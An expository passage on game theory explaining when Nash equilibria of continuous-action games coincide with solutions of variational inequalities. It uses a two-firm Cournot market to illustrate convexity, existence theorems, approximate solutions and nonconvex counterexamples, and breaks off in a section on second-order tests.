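# Nash equilibria as solutions of variational inequalities: when the equivalence holds and what breaks without convexity or monotonicity

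## What are a Nash equilibrium, a game gradient and a variational inequality?

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A variational inequality is a problem defined by a set of points and a rule that assigns a vector to each point. A solution is a point whose vector makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every move from that point to another point in the set. When players choose from a continuum (a quantity, a price, a probability) and their costs are smooth, every Nash equilibrium solves a variational inequality built from the players' derivatives. If each player's cost is also convex in that player's own choice, the two problems have the same solutions. Without convexity, the variational inequality can have further solutions, at which some player could do better by changing their own choice.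 Monotonicity, a condition on all the players' derivatives taken together, is stronger than this convexity. If a game is convex but not monotone, the two problems still have the same solutions, but the game may have several isolated equilibria, and an algorithm may have more trouble finding one.

### Games with continuous actions

In a game with N players and continuous actions, player i chooses an action x_i, a number or a list of numbers, from an action set K_i. The joint action is x = (x_1, ..., x_N), and x_-i stands for the actions of everyone except player i. Each player tries to minimise a cost f_i(x_i, x_-i), which depends on all the actions, although player i controls only x_i. Much of the literature has players maximise payoffs instead; changing the sign turns a payoff into a cost. The set of joint actions is the product K = K_1 × ... × K_N, so no player's choice limits what another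 may choose.

A best response to x_-i is an action that minimises f_i(x_i, x_-i) over K_i. There may be several best responses, or none if the cost keeps falling as the action grows. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action x* in which every player's action is a best response to the rest:

f_i(x_i*, x_-i*) ≤ f_i(x_i, x_-i*) for every x_i in K_i and every player i.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave this definition for finite games, in which each player has a finite list of options and may randomise among them. A randomised choice is a list of non-negative probabilities that sum to one. These lists form a continuum, so Nash's games are also games with continuous actions, and each player's expected cost is linear in their own probabilities.

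A market with two firms will serve as the running example. Firm 1 produces a quantity q1 and firm 2 a quantity q2 of the same good, each at least zero. Production is free, and the market price is 12 − q1 − q2. A firm's profit is its quantity times the price, so the costs are

f_1(q1, q2) = −q1(12 − q1 − q2) = q1² + q1q2 − 12q1,

f_2(q1, q2) = −q2(12 − q1 − q2) = q2² + q1q2 − 12q2.

Suppose that firm 2 produces 2 units. Firm 1's cost is then q1² − 10q1, which is lowest at q1 = 5, where the price is also 5. Producing more than 12 units is never a firm's best choice, because the price would be negative, so restricting both action sets to the interval from 0 to 12 does not change the equilibria. Economists call this kind of market a Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published his theory in 1838. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) uses a price of 14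 minus total output and a production cost of 2 per unit, which gives the same profits.

### Inner products, gradients and convexity

The inner product of two vectors u and v of the same length is ⟨u, v⟩ = u_1v_1 + ... + u_nv_n. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is acute, zero when it is a right angle, and negative when it is obtuse.

The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of partial derivatives of f at x. For a small step d, f changes by approximately ⟨∇f(x), d⟩, so it rises if d makes an acute angle with the gradient and falls if the angle is obtuse. The direction of steepest descent is −∇f(x).

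A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc, a box and an interval are convex, while a ring is not. A function f on a convex set is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it:

f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + tf(y) for all x and y in the set and all t between 0 and 1.

A differentiable function f is convex exactly when its graph lies on or above each of its tangents, that is, when f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y.

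A convex game is one in which every action set is convex and every player's cost is convex in that player's own action when the other actions are held fixed. The market is a convex game. The derivative of firm 1's cost with respect to q1 is 2q1 + q2 − 12, which increases with q1, so the cost is convex in q1. The cost is not jointly convex in q1 and q2, because the product q1q2 makes it curve downwards in some directions. Joint convexity is not needed, since firm 1 controls only q1.

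### The first-order condition for one player

With the other players' actions fixed, a single player faces an ordinary minimisation problem. Suppose the player minimises a differentiable function f on the interval from a to b, and f is smallest at x*. If x* lies strictly inside the interval, the slope there must be zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction would lower f. If x* is the left end a, the player can only move right, so the slope must be zero or positive. If x* is the right end b, the slope must be zero or negative. A minimum at an end can therefore have a non-zero slope, but only if the direction of descent points out of the interval. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, state the same rule for players who maximise, with the signs reversed, and apply it to each coordinate when the action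 set is a box.

The market shows why the ends matter. If firm 2 produces 14 units, firm 1's slope is 2q1 + 2, which is positive at every quantity firm 1 could choose. Firm 1's best response is therefore to produce nothing, where the slope is 2, so looking only for points of zero slope would miss it.

A single inequality covers the inside of the interval and both its ends: f′(x*)(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x between a and b. This version carries over to several dimensions. Let K be a convex set, let x* minimise f over K, and take any other point x in K. Because K is convex, it contains the segment from x* to x, so the player could move a fraction t of the way along it. The move cannot lower the cost, which gives

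[f(x* + t(x − x*)) − f(x*)] / t ≥ 0 for every t above 0 and up to 1.

As t shrinks to zero, the left side tends to the derivative of f in the direction x − x*. Hence

⟨∇f(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

This is the first-order condition. Its derivation uses the convexity of the set K but not the convexity of f. Every minimiser of a differentiable function over a convex set satisfies the condition, but other points can satisfy it too. For example, the function −x² on the interval from −1 to 1 has slope zero at 0, so 0 satisfies the condition even though the function is largest there.

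There is a useful picture of the condition. At a point x* of K, consider all the vectors v that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every move into the set:

N_K(x*) = {v : ⟨v, x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in K}.

This collection is the normal cone of K at x*. If x* is inside K, where movement in every direction is possible, the cone contains only the zero vector. Where the boundary is smooth, the cone is a ray pointing straight out of K, and at a corner it is a wedge. If K is the set of pairs of nonnegative quantities, the normal cone at the corner (0, 0) contains every vector with no positive coordinate. At (6, 0), on the edge, it contains only the vectors (0, v) with v ≤ 0.

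The first-order condition holds exactly when −∇f(x*) lies in the normal cone. This is like a ball that has rolled downhill into a fence. The slope still pulls it straight into the fence, but it can't roll further down by moving along the fence or away from it. Sakos defines the cone with the inequality reversed, so under that convention the gradient itself lies in the cone.

### The game gradient

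With several players there are several cost functions, and each player differentiates only their own, only in their own action. The game gradient collects the results in one vector:

F(x) = (∇_1 f_1(x), ..., ∇_N f_N(x)),

where ∇_i means the gradient in x_i alone. Other names for it are pseudogradient and game mapping. In the market,

F(q1, q2) = (2q1 + q2 − 12, q1 + 2q2 − 12).

Despite its name, the game gradient F is usually not the gradient of any function. If F were the gradient of a twice continuously differentiable function φ, the matrix of derivatives of F, called the game Jacobian, would be symmetric, because the order of differentiation would not matter. But in a two-player game with one-dimensional actions, one off-diagonal entry comes from f_1 and the other from f_2. Since these are different functions, the two entries need not be equal.

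Zero-sum games, in which one player's cost is the other's gain, give the clearest examples of a game gradient F that is not the gradient of any function φ. If player 1 minimises x_1x_2 and player 2 minimises −x_1x_2, then F = (x_2, −x_1). Its off-diagonal derivatives are 1 and −1, whereas those of a true gradient would be equal. The vectors circle the origin clockwise, and integrating F clockwise around the unit circle gives 2π. For a true gradient the integral would be zero, because φ has no net change around a closed loop. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, make the same observation about zero-sum games in general, and it is one reason why the theory of minimisation does not simply carry over to games.

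The two-firm market happens to be an exception. Both off-diagonal derivatives of F equal 1, and F is the gradient of

φ(q1, q2) = q1² + q1q2 + q2² − 12q1 − 12q2.

Games with such a function are called potential games. The function φ differs from each firm's cost and from the sum of the two costs, which contains 2q1q2 where φ has q1q2. The symmetry can fail if the firms sell slightly different goods. With prices 12 − q1 − aq2 and 12 − bq1 − q2, the off-diagonal derivatives of F are a and b, so F is a gradient only if a = b.

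### The variational inequality and its projection form

The variational inequality, or VI, has the same form as the first-order condition for one player, with an arbitrary vector-valued function F in place of the gradient. In the definition that Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, use, solving it means finding a point x* in K with

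⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

The vector F(x*) stays fixed while x ranges over K. If F is the gradient of a function f, the VI is the first-order condition for minimising f over K. If K is the whole space, the VI reduces to F(x*) = 0, because substituting x = x* − F(x*) into the inequality gives −‖F(x*)‖² ≥ 0.

For a game, F is the game gradient and K is the product set. The inner product is then the sum over players i of ⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩, and each term is the left side of that player's first-order condition. In a convex game, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the Nash equilibria.

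The inequality fails at (6, 0), where firm 1 produces its monopoly quantity and firm 2 stays out. The game gradient there is (0, −6), and its inner product with the step (0, 1) to the point (6, 1) is −6, so (6, 0) does not solve the VI. In economic terms, firm 2 would profit from entering because the price is 6 and production is free. In the normal cone picture, −F(6, 0) = (0, 6) points into the set.

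The VI can also be written as an equation. For a closed convex set K, let Proj_K(z) be the point of K nearest to z, of which there is exactly one. Then x* solves the VI if and only if

x* = Proj_K(x* − tF(x*)),

and it makes no difference which positive number t one uses. Read from right to left, the equation describes a step from x* against F, followed by a return to the nearest permitted point. At a solution the return exactly undoes the step.

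The proof rests on a fact about nearest points. A point p of K is the projection of z if and only if

⟨z − p, y − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in K,

so that the line from p out to z makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every line from p into the set. In one direction this is the first-order condition again, since p minimises ½‖y − z‖² over K and the gradient of that function at p is p − z. For the other direction, expand the square:

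‖y − z‖² = ‖p − z‖² + 2⟨p − z, y − p⟩ + ‖y − p‖².

If the inequality holds, the last two terms are not negative, so no y in K is closer to z than p is. Setting z = x* − tF(x*) and p = x*, as *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) does in a proof for players who maximise, turns the inequality into −t⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≤ 0. Dividing by −t gives the VI for any t > 0.

At the failed test point (6, 0), a step with t = ½ leads to (6, 3). This is a permitted pair of quantities, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the equation does not hold. The distance between x and Proj_K(x − tF(x)) therefore measures how far x is from solving the VI. Soleymani and colleagues point out that the step size affects approximate solutions defined in this way, but not exact ones.

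The projection form also shows that the VI has a solution in the most common case, where K is closed, convex and bounded and F is continuous. The map that takes x to Proj_K(x − tF(x)) is then a continuous map from K into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which solves the VI. The proof does not require convex costs or monotonicity, so under these conditions the VI has a solution even when the game has no Nash equilibrium.

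### Early history

Variational inequalities came out of mechanics. In 1959 Antonio Signorini posed a problem about an elastic body resting on a rigid, frictionless surface. Under load, some of the underside presses against the surface and some may lift away, but we don't know beforehand which parts will do which. At each point, either the body touches the surface, which may push back, or there is a gap and no force. The rule for an interval has two similar cases, since the slope must be zero at a solution inside the interval but may be non-zero at a solution at an end. Gaetano Fichera, who had attended Signorini's course, proved at the start of 1963 that the problem has exactly one solution. Guido Stampacchia reached inequalities of the same kind from the theory of partial differential equations in 1964 and gave them their name.

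Nagurney, in lectures on the subject, dates the theory of variational inequalities to Hartman and Stampacchia's *On some non-linear elliptic differential-functional equations* (1966), while Sakos credits Stampacchia's 1964 paper. In these early problems the unknown was a function, such as the shape of a deformed body, and the set K had infinitely many dimensions. Nagurney places the breakthrough for finitely many dimensions, the setting of most games, in 1980, when Stella Dafermos recognised that the conditions for equilibrium in a traffic network form a variational inequality.

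Meanwhile, game theorists had independently arrived at much the same conditions. Nash first proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and in 1951 gave a proof based directly on Brouwer's theorem. The second proof defines a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards options with a higher payoff than the current mixture, and shows that the points this map leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. Gérard Debreu extended this work beyond finite games in 1952. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, let each player's constraints depend on the others' choices, proved that an equilibrium exists, and gave conditions under which there is only one. Those conditions concern a weighted form of the game gradient, with payoffs in place of costs.

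Alain Bensoussan's work brought the two lines together, and Sakos cites his 1974 paper on games with quadratic costs for the equivalence between Nash equilibria and solutions of the VI. *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions* (Pang, 2019) lists that paper with Debreu's and Rosen's among the founding works on games with constraints. In 1990, Patrick Harker and Jong-Shi Pang surveyed the finite-dimensional theory in *Finite-dimensional variational inequality and nonlinear complementarity problems*, with applications including game theory, transport planning and energy modelling. Researchers now usually cite *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems* (Facchinei and Pang, 2003), where the equivalence for convex games is Proposition 1.4.2.

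## Why do the two problems have the same solutions when costs are convex?

Proposition 1.4.2 covers convex games with closed action sets and continuously differentiable costs. In such a game, a joint action x* is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it solves the variational inequality for the game gradient F on the product set K. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games*, restate the result in this form and use it to develop a learning method for players who know only their own actions and the costs they incur. The proof of the proposition has three parts that depend on different assumptions, and only one uses the convexity of the costs.

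### From an equilibrium to the variational inequality

Let x* be a Nash equilibrium. While the others keep to x*_-i, player i's action x_i* minimises f_i over the convex set K_i, so the first-order condition holds:

⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x_i in K_i.

Now take any joint action x in K. Each component x_i belongs to the action set K_i, so all N inequalities hold for it, and adding them up gives

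⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ = Σ_i ⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0.

So x* solves the VI. The argument uses the derivatives, the convexity of the action sets and the product form of K. The product form matters because each term in the sum describes one player moving to x_i while the others stay at x*, and that move must be feasible. If players share a constraint, the move may be infeasible, and an equilibrium can then fail to solve the VI over the joint set.

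Sakos notes that the costs need not be convex for an equilibrium to solve the variational inequality. In 1999, Kassay, Kolumbán and Páles proved a version in which the action sets need not be convex either. They consider only directions in which a player can take arbitrarily short steps without leaving the set, and show that at an equilibrium no player can gain at a positive rate by moving in such a direction.

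### From the variational inequality to each player's condition

Suppose instead that x* solves the VI. Choose a player i and any action x_i in K_i, and let x be the joint action in which player i plays x_i and everyone else plays as in x*. Because K is a product set, it contains x. The difference x − x* is zero in every component except player i's, so all the other terms of the inner product vanish and the VI becomes

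⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0.

This is player i's first-order condition, and the same substitution works for every player. The single inequality over the joint set is therefore equivalent to the N separate inequalities, again without any assumption about the shape of the costs.

The players' units of cost therefore don't affect the set of solutions. If firm 2 in the two-firm market keeps its accounts in cents instead of dollars, the second component of F becomes 100 times as large. This changes the direction of the vector F(x) at most points, but it doesn't change either firm's own condition.

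### From the first-order condition to a best response

What remains is to show that x_i* is a best response. A convex differentiable function lies on or above each of its tangents, so for every x_i in K_i

f_i(x_i, x*_-i) ≥ f_i(x*) + ⟨∇_i f_i(x*), x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ f_i(x*).

The first inequality follows from convexity and the second from the first-order condition. So no action in K_i gives player i a lower cost than x_i*. Since this holds for every player, x* is a Nash equilibrium.

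The proof uses the convexity of the costs only in this step. Without convexity, the first-order condition rules out only improvements that show up in the slope at x_i*. With convexity, it rules out improvements anywhere in K_i. The step applies to each player separately, so if firm 1's cost is convex and firm 2's is not, firm 1 still plays a best response at every solution of the VI, while firm 2 may not.

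The proof works under weaker assumptions than the theorem states. Player i's cost needs to be convex in x_i only when the other players play x*_-i, although x*_-i is rarely known in advance. Convexity can also be weakened to pseudoconvexity, which still makes the first-order condition sufficient for a minimum. None of the three arguments uses monotonicity of F.

### Solving the two-firm market

In the market, F(q1, q2) = (2q1 + q2 − 12, q1 + 2q2 − 12), and both quantities must be at least zero. If both firms produce, neither is at the end of its action set, so both components of F must be zero:

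2q1 + q2 = 12 and q1 + 2q2 = 12.

When both firms produce, the only solution is q1 = q2 = 4. If instead q2 = 0, firm 1's condition gives q1 = 6, but (6, 0) has already failed the test because firm 2 would profit from entering. By symmetry, (0, 6) fails too. So (4, 4) is the only solution of the VI and, because the costs are convex, the only Nash equilibrium.

A direct check gives the same result. When firm 2 produces 4, firm 1's cost is q1² − 8q1 = (q1 − 4)² − 16, which is lowest at q1 = 4. At (4, 4), the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. Both would earn more at (3, 3), where the price is 6 and each profit is 18. But F(3, 3) = (−3, −3), so each firm has an incentive to produce more. The VI contains only the derivative of each firm's cost with respect to its own quantity, so it leaves out the harm that one firm's extra output does to the other.

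Now suppose that a licence limits firm 1 to 3 units. The action sets are the interval from 0 to 3 for firm 1 and all nonnegative quantities for firm 2, so K is still a product set. The old equilibrium is no longer available. Firm 1 produces up to its limit, and firm 2's best response to 3 units is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. At this point

F(3, 4.5) = (6 + 4.5 − 12, 3 + 9 − 12) = (−1.5, 0).

The game gradient is not zero, but for every permitted pair (q1, q2)

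⟨F(3, 4.5), (q1 − 3, q2 − 4.5)⟩ = −1.5(q1 − 3) = 1.5(3 − q1) ≥ 0,

because q1 is at most 3. So (3, 4.5) solves the VI. In the normal cone picture, −F = (1.5, 0) points straight out of K through the edge q1 = 3. No other point qualifies. If firm 1 produced a positive quantity below its limit, both slopes would have to be zero (firm 2 would certainly produce), which happens only at (4, 4), and q1 = 0 fails for the same reason as before.

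The number 1.5 is the rate at which firm 1's profit would rise if it could exceed the limit while firm 2 stayed at 4.5. A slightly more generous licence would raise firm 1's profit at a higher rate, because firm 2 would respond by producing less. With a limit of c units, for c up to 4, firm 2 produces (12 − c)/2 and firm 1 earns 6c − c²/2, which rises at a rate of 3 when c = 3.

### When does a solution exist?

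The theorem leaves open whether either problem has a solution. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give an example in which both players may choose any real number and their costs are

f_1 = ½x_1² − x_1x_2 and f_2 = ½x_2² − (x_1 + 1)x_2.

Each player's cost is a convex parabola in that player's own action. Player 1's best response is x_1 = x_2, and player 2's is x_2 = x_1 + 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both equations, so the game has no equilibrium. The VI on the whole plane reduces to the same two equations, so it has no solution either, and the equivalence holds with both solution sets empty.

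The game has an equilibrium if the actions are bounded. If both players must choose actions in [−M, M], player 2 can no longer choose a larger action than player 1 once player 1 reaches M, and (M, M) is the unique equilibrium. As M grows, this equilibrium moves to infinity.

The general result is the theorem of Hartman and Stampacchia: if K is non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) and F is continuous, the VI has a solution. The earlier argument from Brouwer's theorem took for granted that the projection onto K is continuous. To check this, let p and q be the points of K nearest to u and v. The angle condition for nearest points gives

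⟨u − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0.

Adding these and rearranging gives

‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩ ≤ ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖,

so p and q are never further apart than u and v, which makes the projection continuous.

For a game, F is continuous if each player's derivative ∇_i f_i varies continuously with all the players' actions. A convex game with this property and bounded action sets has a Nash equilibrium, because the VI has a solution and every solution is an equilibrium. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove existence this way. The result also covers the market once its action sets are restricted to [0, 12]. When F is monotone, Brouwer's theorem is not needed, and *An Elementary Proof of the Existence of Solutions* proves existence using only very basic tools.

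Rosen proved existence differently, using the players' best responses. Sakos sets out this kind of proof for games without shared constraints. For each joint action x, let BR(x) be the set of joint actions y in which every y_i is a best response to x_-i. An equilibrium is a point x* that belongs to BR(x*). Brouwer's theorem does not apply because a player may have many best responses and may jump from one to another. In the zero-sum game with costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, where both actions range from −1 to 1, player 1's best response is −1 when x_2 is positive, 1 when x_2 is negative, and any action when x_2 = 0.

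Kakutani's theorem allows for such maps. It guarantees a point x* in BR(x*) if K is convex and compact, each set BR(x) is non-empty and convex, and the limit of best responses is a best response to the limit. In a convex game with bounded action sets and continuous costs, all of this holds:

- A continuous cost attains its minimum on a compact set, so every player has a best response.
- If two actions both minimise a convex cost, so does every action between them, so the best responses form a convex set.
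- Suppose that a sequence of best responses converged to an action that was not a best response to the limit of the others' actions. Some other action would then be strictly cheaper at the limit. By continuity it would already be cheaper late in the sequence, which is a contradiction.

The two routes use convexity at different points. The best-response route needs it to apply Kakutani's theorem, which requires each player's set of best responses to be convex. If a player's cost is −x_1² on the interval from −1 to 1, the best responses are just the two end points, which don't form a convex set, so the theorem doesn't apply. On the VI route, the fixed point exists for any continuous F, and convexity is used only to show that it is an equilibrium. The best-response route doesn't require derivatives, however, and it also works for quasi-convex costs, those for which the actions that cost at most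 a given amount always form a convex set. Facchinei and Kanzow state the existence theorem in this more general form.

### What an approximate solution guarantees

Algorithms usually stop near a solution of the VI, not exactly at one, so one needs to know how much the players could still gain at such a point. Assume that the action sets are bounded. The VI gap at x is

G(x) = max over y in K of ⟨F(x), x − y⟩.

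G(x) is never negative, because y = x gives zero, and it equals zero exactly when x solves the VI. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities*, call x an ε-solution if G(x) ≤ ε.

The corresponding measure for the game starts from the Nikaido-Isoda function, also known as the Ky Fan function:

Ψ(x, y) = Σ_i [f_i(x_i, x_-i) − f_i(y_i, x_-i)].

The ith term of Ψ(x, y) is the amount player i would save by switching from x_i to y_i while the others stayed put. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced this function to improve on Nash's existence theorem. Let V(x) be the maximum of Ψ(x, y) over y in K. Since each y_i appears in only one term, V(x) is the sum of the most each player could save by switching alone. It is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, whether or not the costs are convex.

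A joint action is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can save more than ε by changing their own action alone. In a convex game, every point with a VI gap of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. To see this, rearrange the tangent inequality for player i's cost at x:

f_i(x_i, x_-i) − f_i(y_i, x_-i) ≤ ⟨∇_i f_i(x), x_i − y_i⟩.

Adding these inequalities over the players gives Ψ(x, y) ≤ ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, and maximising both sides over y gives V(x) ≤ G(x). If G(x) ≤ ε, the players' largest savings add up to at most ε. None of these savings is negative, so no single player can save more than ε.

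In Nash's finite games, each player's expected cost is linear in that player's own probabilities. The tangent inequality is then an equality, so the gap equals the total saving. The same holds in the zero-sum game above, where costs are also linear and both measures equal |x_1| + |x_2|.

Cavazzuti, Pappalardo and Passacantando (2002), in *Nash Equilibria, Variational Inequalities and Dynamical Systems*, add a bound from below. Their measures are zero or negative, so the signs here are reversed. In their ordering for convex games, the largest saving of any single player lies between two quantities built from derivatives. The lower one is the largest value, over all players i and actions y_i, of

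⟨∇_i f_i(y_i, x_-i), x_i − y_i⟩.

This lower bound takes the derivative at y_i, the action to which the player moves, as the Minty form of the variational inequality does. It follows from the tangent at y_i, just as the upper bound follows from the tangent at x_i. Cavazzuti and colleagues let moves range over a whole cone of directions, so their upper quantity is either zero or infinite. Keeping the moves inside K gives the finite bound G(x).

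The market illustrates the ordering, with both quantities between 0 and 12:

| Outputs | Lower bound | Largest saving of one firm | Total saving V | VI gap G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4.1, 4.1) | 0.01125 | 0.0225 | 0.045 | 2.46 |
| (3, 3) | 1.125 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 54 |
| (6, 0) | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 72 |

At (3, 3), for example, each firm's best response is 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. The gap instead extends each firm's cost slope of −3 in a straight line to an output of 12, which gives 3 × 9 = 27 per firm, or 54 in total. Neither firm wants to produce more than 6 units, so we could restrict the action sets to the interval from 0 to 6. This would cut the gap to 18, but each firm could still save only 2.25. A large gap may therefore only mean that the action sets are large, although a small gap does guarantee that neither firm can save much by changing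 its output.

Near (4, 4) the gap overstates the savings even more. If both firms produce 4 + d for a small positive d, the gap is about 24d, while the total saving is 4.5d². A small saving still implies a fairly small gap. Suppose that player i's derivative changes by at most L per unit of the player's own movement, that the action set has diameter D, and that g is player i's contribution to the gap. Moving a fraction t of the way to the action that attains g saves the player at least tg − ½Lt²D². If g/(LD²) is at most 1, setting t to this value gives a saving of at least g²/(2LD²). No player can save more than ε at an ε-Nash equilibrium, so g is at most D√(2Lε) when ε is small. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as the square root of ε, but not always as fast as ε.

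In practice, the gap G(x) is easier to compute than V(x). Computing V(x) requires solving every player's minimisation problem exactly, while computing G(x) requires only minimising a linear function over each action set. If the action set is a box or the set of probability vectors, the derivatives give the answer directly.

Both measures can be small far from an equilibrium. A single player with cost 0.001x² on the interval from −1 to 1 has a gap of only 0.004 at x = 1, although the minimum is at 0. But if a game has continuous costs, bounded action sets and only one equilibrium, any sequence of points along which V tends to zero converges to that equilibrium, because V is continuous and is zero only there. Cavazzuti and colleagues call such a game Tykhonov well posed.

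### Convex costs with kinks

Some convex costs have no derivative at certain points, for instance where a tariff or a wage rate changes. Subgradients take the place of the gradient there. A vector g is a subgradient of a convex function f at x if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨g, y − x⟩ for every y,

so that the line or plane through the graph at x with slope g stays on or below the graph. At a smooth point inside the function's domain the gradient is the only subgradient, while at a kink there is a whole range of them. The subgradients of |x| at zero are all the numbers from −1 to 1.

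The variational inequality then asks for a point x* in K together with one subgradient g_i of each player's cost, taken in that player's own action at x*, such that

Σ_i ⟨g_i, x_i − x_i*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K.

Pang states the equivalence in this form for convex costs. The proof that a solution of the VI is an equilibrium is as before, with the definition of a subgradient in place of the tangent inequality. The proof that an equilibrium solves the VI now needs convex costs, because it relies on a theorem of convex analysis that a minimiser always has a subgradient satisfying the first-order condition. Flam and Ruszczynski (1994) use that theorem in *Noncooperative Convex Games* for costs that are finite on and around the permitted set.

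Suppose that, in place of the licence, firm 1 pays overtime of 2 for each unit beyond the third, which adds 2 max(0, q1 − 3) to its cost. When firm 2 produces 4.5, the slope of firm 1's cost is −1.5 just below 3 units and 0.5 just above, so the subgradients at the kink are all the numbers from −1.5 to 0.5. These include zero, and firm 2's slope at (3, 4.5) is also zero, so (3, 4.5) solves the VI and is a Nash equilibrium. Firm 1 produces the same output as under the licence, although it is now free to produce more.

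## What does the variational inequality find when a cost is not convex?

If a cost is not convex, the last step of the proof fails, and a player who satisfies the first-order condition may not be playing a best response. The solutions of the VI still include all the Nash equilibria, but may also include other points.

### Costs with more than one stationary point

The simplest example has a single player, who chooses x between −1 and 1 at a cost of −x². With one player, a Nash equilibrium is just a minimum of the cost, so the equilibria are −1 and 1. The game gradient is F(x) = −2x, and a solution of the VI is a point x* with

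−2x*(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x between −1 and 1.

At x* = 1 the left side is 2(1 − x), and at x* = −1 it is 2(x + 1). Both are nonnegative for every feasible x, so both equilibria solve the VI. At x* = 0 the left side is zero for every x, so 0 is also a solution, even though it maximizes the player's cost. At every other point the slope is non-zero and the player can move in both directions, so the inequality fails.

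The tangent inequality fails at 0, where the tangent is horizontal and the graph of −x² lies below it instead of above. The guarantee for approximate solutions fails for the same reason. At x = 0.01 the VI gap is only 0.0198, but the player could reduce their cost by 0.9999 by moving to either end.

A solution of the VI can also be a minimum that is not the lowest one. Suppose the player's cost is (x² − 1)² + 0.3x on the interval from −2 to 2. The graph has two valleys with a hill between them, and the term 0.3x makes the left valley deeper. The derivative 4x³ − 4x + 0.3 is zero at three points. Both ends of the interval fail the first-order condition, so these three points are the only solutions:

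| Solution of the VI | Cost | Second derivative | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.036 | −0.305 | 8.87 | Global minimum |
| 0.075 | 1.011 | −3.93 | Local maximum |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | 7.06 | Local minimum |

At 0.960, the player could lower its cost by about 0.6 by moving to −1.036. But every small move raises the cost, and a player moving there gradually would have to pass through a local maximum, where the cost is 1.011.

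### A game with solutions but no equilibrium

With one player and a bounded action set, a continuous cost always has a minimum, so an equilibrium exists. With two players there may be none. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, both between −1 and 1. Player 1 wants to be close to player 2 and has the cost (x − y)². Player 2 wants to be far away and has the cost −(x − y)². Differentiating each cost in its owner's action gives

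F(x, y) = (2(x − y), 2(x − y)).

Every point on the diagonal of the square solves the VI, because both components are zero when x = y. There are no other solutions. If x were greater than y, both slopes would be positive. A positive slope satisfies the first-order condition only at the left end of the interval, so both players would be at −1, which contradicts x > y. If x were less than y, the same argument would put both players at 1, which is also a contradiction.

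Every Nash equilibrium solves the VI, so an equilibrium would have to be a point (t, t) on the diagonal. Player 2's cost is zero there, but player 2 could lower it to −(1 + |t|)², which is at most −1, by moving to the farther end of the interval, 1 + |t| away. Hence the game has no Nash equilibrium unless the players may randomise.

At every solution on the diagonal, player 1, whose cost is convex in x, plays a best response, while player 2 plays the worst response available. By the theorem of Hartman and Stampacchia, the VI would have a solution whether or not the costs were convex, so finding one is no evidence that the game has an equilibrium.

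The VI can still narrow the search for equilibria. If we can find all its solutions, we can check each one by computing how much each player could lower their cost by changing only their own strategy. In this game every solution fails the check, so no equilibrium exists. If we had checked only one solution and it had failed, another could still have been an equilibrium.

### Quasi-Nash equilibria

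Jong-Shi Pang and Gesualdo Scutari named these points quasi-Nash equilibria in 2011, in *Nonconvex Games with Side Constraints*. A quasi-Nash equilibrium is a joint action at which every player satisfies the first-order condition. When the action sets are convex and no player's choice restricts another's, this is the same as a solution of the VI. Huang and Zhang define the concept this way for two players, and Arefizadeh and Nedić extend the definition to any number of players.

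*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) calls the same concept a first-order Nash equilibrium and lists "variational Nash equilibrium" and "game-stationary equilibrium" as alternative names. In two-player zero-sum games it is also a min-max critical point. The term "variational Nash equilibrium" can be confusing, because "variational equilibrium" has a more specific meaning in games with shared constraints.

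A "critical Nash equilibrium" is a narrower concept because it requires every player's own gradient to be zero, which rules out many equilibria at the edge of an action set. In the two-firm market with a licence for 3 units, the game gradient at the Nash equilibrium (3, 4.5) is (−1.5, 0), so this point is a quasi-Nash equilibrium but not a critical one.

### Second-order tests

At a local Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by a small enough change to their own action. Every Nash equilibrium is also a local Nash equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is quasi-Nash, because deriving the first-order condition requires only arbitrarily small changes. In the example with two valleys, −1.036 is a Nash equilibrium, 0.960 is only a local one, and 0.075 is only quasi-Nash.

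Second derivatives can often tell these points apart. Let H_i be the own-action Hessian of player i, the matrix of second derivatives of f_i with respect to the components of x_i. If player i moves by a short step d while the others stay put, then

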